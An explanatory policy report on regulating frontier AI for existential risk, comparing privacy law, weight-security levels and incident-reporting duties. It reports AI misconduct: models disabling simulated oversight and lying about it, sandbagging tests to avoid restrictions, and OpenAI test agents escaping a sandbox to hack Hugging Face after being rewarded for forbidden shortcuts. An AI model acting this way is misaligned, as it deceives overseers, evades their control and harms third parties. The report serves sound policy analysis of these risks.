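# Where a government should regulate frontier AI when existential risk is a concern: beyond privacy and security rules

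## The decision a government faces

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must already follow privacy law, which limits what an organisation may do with information about people, and security rules, which limit who may obtain dangerous technology and set out how its owners must protect it. Legislators wrote neither with human extinction in mind. That worry goes back to founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, and it reached a wide public in May 2023, when many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A government that shares the concern, even in part, has to decide whether its existing rules are enough for the most advanced systems and, if they are not, where to add further rules.

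### Frontier AI and existential risk

General-purpose AI can do many jobs, such as writing text and software, analysing images and operating a computer, whereas most older AI programs did only one, such as recognising faces or playing chess. The core of a general-purpose system is a model, a very large set of numbers (the model weights) that training adjusts to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them, so which models count changes as the technology advances.

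A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. There are few frontier developers because entering the field is expensive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs that assessment, which drew on over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Developers also use new models inside the company before, or without, releasing them to the public. This is called internal use.

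Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part covers a world in which people survive but never regain a say over their future. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. Forecasters often ask about catastrophes of this smaller kind, so their figures may not be estimates of existential risk.

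### Three routes to catastrophe

The first route is deliberate misuse. A small group could use a model to design and release a virus deadlier and more contagious than any natural one. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. For example, an AI agent could copy itself to outside servers, hide its activity and defeat every attempt to switch it off. The third is a seizure of power by a few people. A president or a company's chief executive could use AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials whose refusal would normally stop a coup.

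Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) names misuse and loss of control as the two broad paths that worry experts. The seizure of power should be treated as a separate path, because the wrongdoer may be the developer or the government itself. Securing the model weights helps against a terrorist, but it does much less about a system that its own developer cannot control, and nothing about a developer's leaders who already have access to the weights.

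### How experts rate the danger

The most commonly cited figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled published AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the median respondent saw a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high figures. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, while a quarter gave 1% or less. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this spread that the field cannot agree on anything.

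These numbers may be skewed by who answered the survey and how the questions were worded. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. People with strong views may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts thinks that employees of frontier developers are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which it drew its names. Wording can also change a forecast substantially. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date by which they gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated was 2098.

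The answers about extinction are steadier than that. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends them by noting that three of four differently worded questions in the 2023 round produced a median of 5%, and the fourth produced 10%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that round, the share of respondents who gave more than 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the wording. These results show that the answers are fairly consistent, but not that they are right.

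Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person may still think a disaster 10% likely while worrying more, day to day, about fraud or bias. Critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that attention to speculative futures draws research and regulation away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

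An expert in machine learning may not be an expert in its dangers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the respondents who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the research may raise concern, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read it.

Panels of forecasters give lower figures, for a different event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026 estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2% if AI is still merely a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Some of these forecasters expected smaller disasters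 to bring in protective laws before anything so large could happen, and a forecast that is low because it assumes regulation is a poor argument against regulating.

A panel of 272 specialists convened by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sounded more alarmed. They judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But they defined catastrophic harm as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a threshold far below extinction.

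*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), though the meaning of "doom" varies between estimates. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

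A legislator should therefore not treat 10% as a measurement. The surveys support the weaker claim that a large share of the people who know the technology best do not consider the risk negligible, and that many of them put it at a level no regulator would accept from an aircraft or a medicine. Respondents do not agree on the remedy. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

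### What the International AI Safety Report says about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy them where the systems have the access and opportunity to do harm. The tendency can arise without a malicious designer, because training can leave a model with goals its developer never intended, which researchers call misalignment.

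They concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in the relevant areas. The evidence came mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored lower than usual on tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. However, agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power.

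Some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction, while others expect that it will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues do not settle this dispute or recommend a policy. They do identify a problem for lawmakers: nobody can yet say with confidence how capable a model must be before it is dangerous enough to justify compulsory safeguards.

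Their evidence stops before December 2025 and is partly out of date. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke out of a developer's test environment and attacked outside systems. The National Law Review treats the episode as a warning about rules that rely on human oversight. People regained control, so it was not loss of control in the severe sense, but it makes it harder to describe evasion of oversight as confined to staged experiments.

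### AI that helps to build its successor

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Suppose a model writes code and runs experiments for the next model. If the next model is better at that work, it can help produce a third one sooner. Researchers have studied mathematically whether each round would come faster than the last, or slower as the easy improvements run out, but they disagree a good deal about the answer. In the extreme case, called full self-improvement, a system plans and builds its successor with practically no human involvement.

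Researchers disagree about whether self-improving AI already exists. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said it does, while 35% thought it was between three and 25 years away. Some of this disagreement is probably about the definition, which can cover anything from a programmer's assistant to a laboratory without people. Thirty percent found it very plausible that such a system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not plausible at all. The sample is small, and the figures show little more than that the concern is common.

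Self-improvement matters to a regulator because it shortens AI development and removes people from it. Most governance frameworks assume that a person can observe a system, judge it and step in. According to the National Law Review, when AI does most of the research, the current system may make the most consequential decisions about the next one. All of this can happen during internal use, before a consumer regulator has a product to examine.

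### Four choices inside one question

"Where should we regulate?" bundles together four decisions, and a proposal that settles only one or two of them cannot become a workable law.

A government has to choose which harm it wants to prevent. Rules against misuse by outsiders deal mainly with customers and thieves, but preventing loss of control requires rules for the model itself and for what its developer lets it do. The government also has to choose whether a rule takes effect at training, internal use, public release or later use by customers, because a rule that starts at release is too late for a system that escapes during testing.

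The government must also choose a trigger, the fact that brings a duty into force. It could be the amount of computing used in training, a result on a test of dangerous abilities, or the share of AI research that AI itself carries out. Much current practice sorts systems by intended use, such as lending or hiring, and so misses a model that has no fixed purpose but can write code and act alone. The last choice is who bears the duty. The developer is the obvious candidate, but a rule can also bind the owners of data centres, the businesses that use the model, or a named individual. For highly autonomous systems, the National Law Review favours naming a senior person with the authority to pause the system, like the supervisors brokerage firms must appoint.

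### Privacy, security and interventionist rules

Privacy rules protect people from misuse of information about them. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, a company needs a lawful ground before it trains a model on personal data. A company that has one meets this requirement however powerful the model becomes.

A security rule restricts who can access something dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Such a restriction can be severe for the company, but it leaves open whether anyone should build a stronger model.

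An interventionist rule lets the state delay the development of a system, attach conditions to it or forbid it. The strictest current example is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in 2026. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the bill would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal body has set safety rules, and permanently ban "superintelligent" systems that surpass human cognition and resist shutdown. A much milder rule, such as requiring approval before a model helps to train its successor, would also be interventionist.

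| | Lawful ground for personal data | June 2026 export directive | Sanders/Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Misuse of personal information | Access by foreign nationals | Systems that escape human control |
| Stage | Any use of the data, including training | After release | Development |
| Trigger | Presence of personal data | Two models named by the government | "Advanced" or "superintelligent" AI |
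| Actor | Whoever decides how and why to use the data | Anthropic | AI developers |

Only the bill directly addresses loss of control, but it also has the vaguest trigger. Establishing that an unfinished model will surpass human cognition is far harder than checking whether a dataset contains names and addresses, and a developer has every reason to dispute the finding. An intervention triggered by self-improvement faces the same problem unless the law sets a measurable threshold.

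An official first checks what privacy law and security rules already cover, since a new power is needed only where they leave a gap. The official then decides when to act. Bengio and colleagues warn that early action can entrench ineffective rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. The next decision is which stage of AI development to regulate. If the official chooses self-improvement, they have to understand how AI research by AI could speed up progress, write a threshold into law, find a way to measure it and decide what happens when a developer crosses it. They then have to work out inspection and enforcement, and finally consider how much one government can achieve alone.

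## Checking what privacy law already covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best test of what privacy law can do about frontier AI. It has applied since May 2018 and governs what organisations do with personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Companies based elsewhere must also follow it if they offer services to people in the EU. National data protection authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or forbid it to use the data.

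Frontier developers fall under the GDPR because they train their models on personal data. They use vast amounts of text, much of it copied from the public web, which contains many names, opinions and medical histories. Developers handle personal data when they collect this text, when they train on it, and when customers type personal details into the finished product.

### What a developer has to do

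Developers rarely have permission from the people whose words they copied, so they tend to rely on a lawful ground called legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities agree common positions, explained how this ground applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). The developer must first name a lawful and specific interest, such as building a chatbot to assist users. It must then show that it needs the personal data and has no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. Finally, it must check that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. An authority judging that last point can consider whether those people could reasonably expect such a use, and whether they knew that their data was online.

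The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means a company may use only as much personal data as its purpose requires. This works well for a hospital booking system, which does not need to record a patient's religion. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer can argue that almost any text makes the model better at something.

People also have the right to ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, to object to some uses of it and, in many cases, to have it erased. A developer can usually meet such a request for its stored training text if it can find the person's data there. Whether the request also covers the model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

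The EDPB rejected the view that a finished model is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data from it directly, and an insignificant chance that it would reveal such data in answer to a query, even by accident. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), France's data protection authority treats this analysis as a legal duty for every model trained on personal data, whatever the result.

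Whether a model contains personal data also affects what happens after unlawful training. If it does, authorities decide case by case whether the original breach makes later use of the model unlawful too, and another company that deploys the model should check how the developer trained it. If the developer has made the model anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies. A developer could therefore train a model unlawfully and still be allowed to run it.

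### Why erasure is hard after training

An engineer can delete a person's record from a database because it is stored in a known place, but model weights have no such place. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts billions of weights very slightly. This repeats across the whole collection, so each document leaves a faint trace in weights that also hold traces of everything else. The model may still be able to recite some passages almost word for word, particularly ones that appeared many times.

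The only sure way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it. Retraining a frontier model for each request would cost far too much. A cheaper method, machine unlearning, trains the finished model a little further so that it stops producing the material, but it is hard to prove that the information is gone, and an unusual prompt or later training can sometimes bring it back. Developers can also filter the model's answers, but this leaves the weights unchanged.

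EU lawmakers are preparing to accept this limit. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes a proposed rule for sensitive data, such as health records, that accidentally ends up in training material. Developers who find such data would have to erase it. If erasure is impossible or clearly disproportionate, for example because the model has memorised the data, they could instead prevent its disclosure or further use.

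### Italy's cases against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has used the GDPR against AI companies more forcefully than most such authorities have. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The Garante suspended the order on 11 April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, and imposed conditions that included a public information campaign. ChatGPT returned to Italy that month.

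The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It accused the company of failing to report the data breach, identify a lawful ground before training its models, inform people properly, check users' ages, and run the campaign. None of the charges concerned what the models could do.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the entire decision, including the fine, because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, more than eight months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then. The court held that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland,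 and it did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

Lawyers disagree about what will happen to the accusations. The law firm ADVANT Nctm presumes that the Irish authority will take them up (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Christakis and Monga doubt that it can, because its power comes from the company's Irish base and the conduct ended before that base existed (*Establish, Then Escape?*, 2026). If they are right, a foreign company could launch in Europe, wait for investigations to begin, and then escape them by opening an office there. No higher court has endorsed that reading. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*).

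DeepSeek may be the next test. In January 2025 the Garante ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy, after the company replied that it did not operate there and was not subject to European law. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its leading model, so anyone in Italy could still download and run it. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the company separately, and Christakis and Monga warn that under the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all of those cases at once by opening an office in the EU.

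Other large privacy fines have also been challenged in court. PPC Land reports that European authorities have announced €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, of which about €2.8 billion has been annulled by courts or is being contested by companies. The Garante has continued to issue fines. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000 for faults that included a late privacy risk assessment and weak protection for children, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*.

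### American orders to delete models

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has ordered companies to delete models built on personal data, which is a stronger remedy than a fine. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

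Deleting the whole model avoids having to find one person's data in the weights, and it takes away what the company gained by breaking the rules. A European authority might do something similar, since it can order a company to erase personal data and the EDPB accepts that some models contain it. The American cases involved narrow products that were fairly cheap to replace. A frontier developer would lose far more, and the threat alone might make it more careful about its data. But it could still train a replacement on lawful data, and that model could be just as dangerous.

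### Changes to the GDPR

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One clause would state that a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* traces the clause through negotiations among national governments in the Council of the EU. A February 2026 compromise kept it, a May version moved it into the law's explanatory preamble, and in September it returned to the binding text as Article 88 bis.

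The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The privacy group noyb called it "digital expropriation". According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, noyb argued that AI companies' interests would be presumed to prevail over those of the people whose data they use. European Law Blog gives a more measured account, in which the three-part test would remain but lawmakers would already have decided part of what each developer must now prove.

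The meaning of personal data is also disputed. noyb objects that the governments want to narrow the definition, whereas Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that they would keep it. The disagreement is probably about a new article on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Under it, the same records could count as personal data for the company that holds the key to the codes but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The definition would then stay the same but cover less in practice.

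None of this is law yet. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position when the governments agreed theirs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. A companion law that took effect in July 2026 has already made a smaller change. According to Barczentewicz, it lets more companies use sensitive data to detect bias in AI systems when strictly necessary. Neither law would add a test of a model's dangerous abilities to the GDPR, and Article 88 bis would make training easier to justify.

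### Could privacy law slow dangerous development?

Privacy law is attractive as a safety tool mainly because it already exists. A parliament may take years to pass an AI safety law, while the Garante took ten days to act against ChatGPT. The GDPR also applies during training, which a rule about products on the market would miss. Before any high-risk use of personal data, a company must assess the impact in writing. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it must consult the authority, which can forbid the plan, so on paper the process is close to licensing.

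An ambitious authority could try to include extinction among the risks. The EDPB allows authorities to consider "the possible further consequences of the processing" when they weigh a developer's interests against other people's, and a catastrophe would affect the people whose data went into the model. The developer would answer that the danger comes from the model's abilities and is unrelated to anyone's personal data, and a court might well agree. Even if the authority won, the developer could remove the personal data and carry on.

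Limits on data could still slow training. Models have generally improved as developers trained them on more text, and a rule that required consent from everyone mentioned in that text would prevent developers from using much of the web. They would have to license, clean or replace the text they lost. Nobody knows how long that would take, because no authority has imposed such a rule, and the EU is moving in the opposite direction.

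Such a slowdown would also miss some of the most worrying abilities. Developers increasingly teach models to program and do mathematics by setting them problems whose answers a computer can check. The models still start from general text, but the problems contain almost no personal data. Programming is the skill most important for a model to help build its successor. Strict privacy rules might therefore leave a model with less information about people while its ability to do AI research kept growing.

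Halting an AI service can have little effect on development. The Italian order kept ChatGPT from users in one country for a few weeks, but OpenAI remained free to train its next model in the United States.

### A lawful model can still be dangerous

Suppose a developer trains a model on computer code, licensed textbooks without personal details, and synthetic data (material generated by another model). The developer keeps good records, answers every request for access and passes the EDPB's test for anonymity. The model can also help a terrorist design a virus, and it behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. This developer may have complied fully with the GDPR, and a data protection authority would have no ground to delay the training or demand a test of the model's abilities. A much weaker chatbot could break the law by reciting strangers' telephone numbers.

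Privacy law leaves the widest gap when a developer uses a model internally. A model that writes code and runs experiments for its successor may handle hardly any personal data. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement, but only significant decisions about individuals, such as refusing someone a loan. It doesn't cover decisions about how to train the next model, even when they have serious consequences.

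A legislator could add capability tests to the GDPR, but data protection authorities would then need staff who can evaluate frontier models and legal powers that apply even when no personal data is involved. Those changes would effectively create a new safety law. The GDPR is still useful to anyone drafting such a law, because it already requires developers to document how they use personal data in training, and a safety regulator could build on those records.

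## Checking what security rules already cover

Security rules cover some dangers that privacy law doesn't, because they apply to a model whether or not it contains personal data. But "security" can refer to three different jobs for a developer: stopping thieves from copying its model weights, keeping its own AI systems inside the computers where it runs them (containment), and stopping customers from using a finished model to attack other people.

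A company can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. For example, a developer might keep a model's weights secure in a guarded data centre while a customer uses the model through the ordinary website to write software that breaks into a hospital's computers and steals patient records.

### Protecting model weights

The best-known way to describe how well a developer protects its weights is a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024). Each security level (SL) corresponds to the strongest attackers that a system can probably keep out.

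| Level | Attackers the system can probably keep out |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those institutions when the target is a top priority |

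To build the scale, the researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They estimated how easily each class of attacker could use each method, and used those estimates to work out which defences each level needs. A developer at SL2 keeps the weights only on servers and logs every sensitive use of them. At SL3, even authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, which slows theft because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes.

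RAND offered these lists as guidance, not as a compliance regime. If a legislator copied them into law, an inspector could check a developer's claim to have reached SL2 with more confidence than a claim to have reached SL5. This is because the experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed about states, whose most advanced operations rarely become public.

Researchers are still developing the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the top level into a detailed standard for data centres. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the 2024 study's lead author, proposes a US national effort to reach that level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to the techniques that developers use to improve their models. These techniques are harder to guard than weights because an employee can reveal one in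 a brief conversation.

Weight security matters to a regulator because every other rule about a model depends on the developer still controlling it. A government might require a developer to block requests for help with weapons and to report suspicious customers, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model on private computers, train it to stop refusing, and report nobody. If the government later orders the developer to withdraw the model, the stolen copy will still work.

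The thief also avoids paying for training, the most expensive step. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

A developer that publishes its model's weights, as DeepSeek did, lawfully gives everyone the same freedom to use the model that a thief would have, and nobody can recall the copies. Rules against theft therefore give little protection from a dangerous model unless the government also decides whether the developer may publish it.

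### Security duties in Europe and California

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect the model and the physical equipment that holds it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it meets the Act.

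Companies that sign must set a security goal that names the attackers their defences should stop, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. They must then adopt defences that meet it and maintain them throughout the model's life. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that the requirements cover physical security and insider threats as well as hackers. The approach resembles RAND's scale, except that each company sets its own goal.

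California leaves even more to the developer. SB 53, a state law signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and govern internal use, according to the National Law Review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Britain has only a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which the government wants to make a global standard.

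The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Later that month it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that some requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring of released models, while others covered copyright and training data.

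Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said about ten companies received the security questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had written to OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

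A company receives a request for information before any formal accusation. It must answer by a deadline and risks a fine if its answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading. If the answer is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. A developer with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

European politicians disagree about whether these powers are sufficient. Members of the European Parliament warned that the powers were inadequate for models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. A Commission official replied that the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, would together provide a high level of security. She accepted that negotiations over another cybersecurity law might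 reveal gaps. In a European Commission (2026) press release dated 7 July, Virkkunen said that the EU had "strong foundations in place".

### Customers who use a model to attack others

Computer-crime law deals with misuse mainly by punishing the attacker. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into someone else's computer, and European countries have similar offences. Someone who tells a model to break into a bank's computers is liable in much the same way as someone who uses any other hacking program. The threat of prosecution may deter people who fear arrest, but it does little to stop a gang in a country that refuses to hand over suspects.

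Developers can stop some attacks earlier by filtering requests and closing suspicious accounts. The EU's Code requires signatories to address cyberattacks by a model, among other risks. In California, the safeguards depend largely on what the developer has promised. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

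Computer-crime law is much harder to apply when no person orders the attack. Its main offences depend on what someone knew or intended, and an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps on its own, cannot stand trial. A prosecutor would have to find someone at the company who had that knowledge or intent.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking and had placed the agents in a test environment without internet access (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to do well in the test.

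Around 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into other organisations' systems and part of OpenAI's own network. An agent with such access poses a similar threat to a disloyal employee, which developers have to plan for from SL3 upwards.

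Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) published its account on 21 July.

OpenAI later acknowledged that it had missed earlier signs. In May an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training might have encouraged the behaviour, because some models had received rewards after completing tasks by forbidden means.

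The evidence about these missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period did not include the decisions OpenAI's staff made in May and June.

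Other developers have had similar failures. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes an earlier case from May 2026, in which OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. A June breach of an Australian government health portal also became public later.

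### Duties before and after the attack

Before its agents escaped, OpenAI was already required by the AI Act to assess and reduce serious risks from frontier models on the EU market, but the Commission could not enforce this until about three weeks after the attack. It was also unclear whether the Act covered the two models involved. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, when the incident was already under way. It never intended to release the other, an internal research model that drove most of the intrusion. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it uncertain whether the Act applies to purely internal models.

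SB 53 covers internal use more clearly. OpenAI had to publish its framework and regularly send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But LawAI points out a developer can limit what officials learn by assessing those risks less thoroughly. Neither law required OpenAI to get permission for the test or specified which warning sign should end it.

Reporting duties begin only after something has gone wrong, and it was also unclear whether they applied. The AI Act requires developers to report a "serious incident", which covers deaths and serious injuries, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage.

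The Commission reads the duty more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches, but its guidelines do not bind courts. OpenAI informed the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but, according to LawAI, did not report the RubyGems incident.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Three of the four categories of incident apply only after serious harm has happened. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

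New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate an incident before it knows whether it must report it, even though reports are supposed to produce that information. LawAI recommends that California require developers to report the theft of unreleased weights, the evasion of their controls and any autonomous cyberattack, even if nobody is harmed. OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

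Investigators have other powers once they know about an attack. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents. These inquiries may establish who was at fault, but they cannot undo an attack.

### The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to hold companies responsible for hacking by their AI agents. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act after a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage.

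The bill would also make a developer criminally and civilly liable for failing to adopt reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop the conduct.

If a similar attack happened under this law, the developer could hardly deny knowing about its agents' abilities, since the test was meant to measure them. The dispute would be over whether the safeguards were reasonable, and the developer could cite the closed test environment while a prosecutor could cite the ignored alert. This should give companies a strong reason to stop a test when warnings appear. The phrase "had reason to know" would also make it riskier for a company to avoid testing in order to claim ignorance.

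The bill still has to become law, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. Liability is also limited as a protection against existential risk, because a company can compensate Hugging Face, but no court would be left after an extinction. The threat of punishment therefore has to deter developers beforehand, and it may not deter one that considers disaster unlikely or expects a rival to cause it first.

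### Six harms compared

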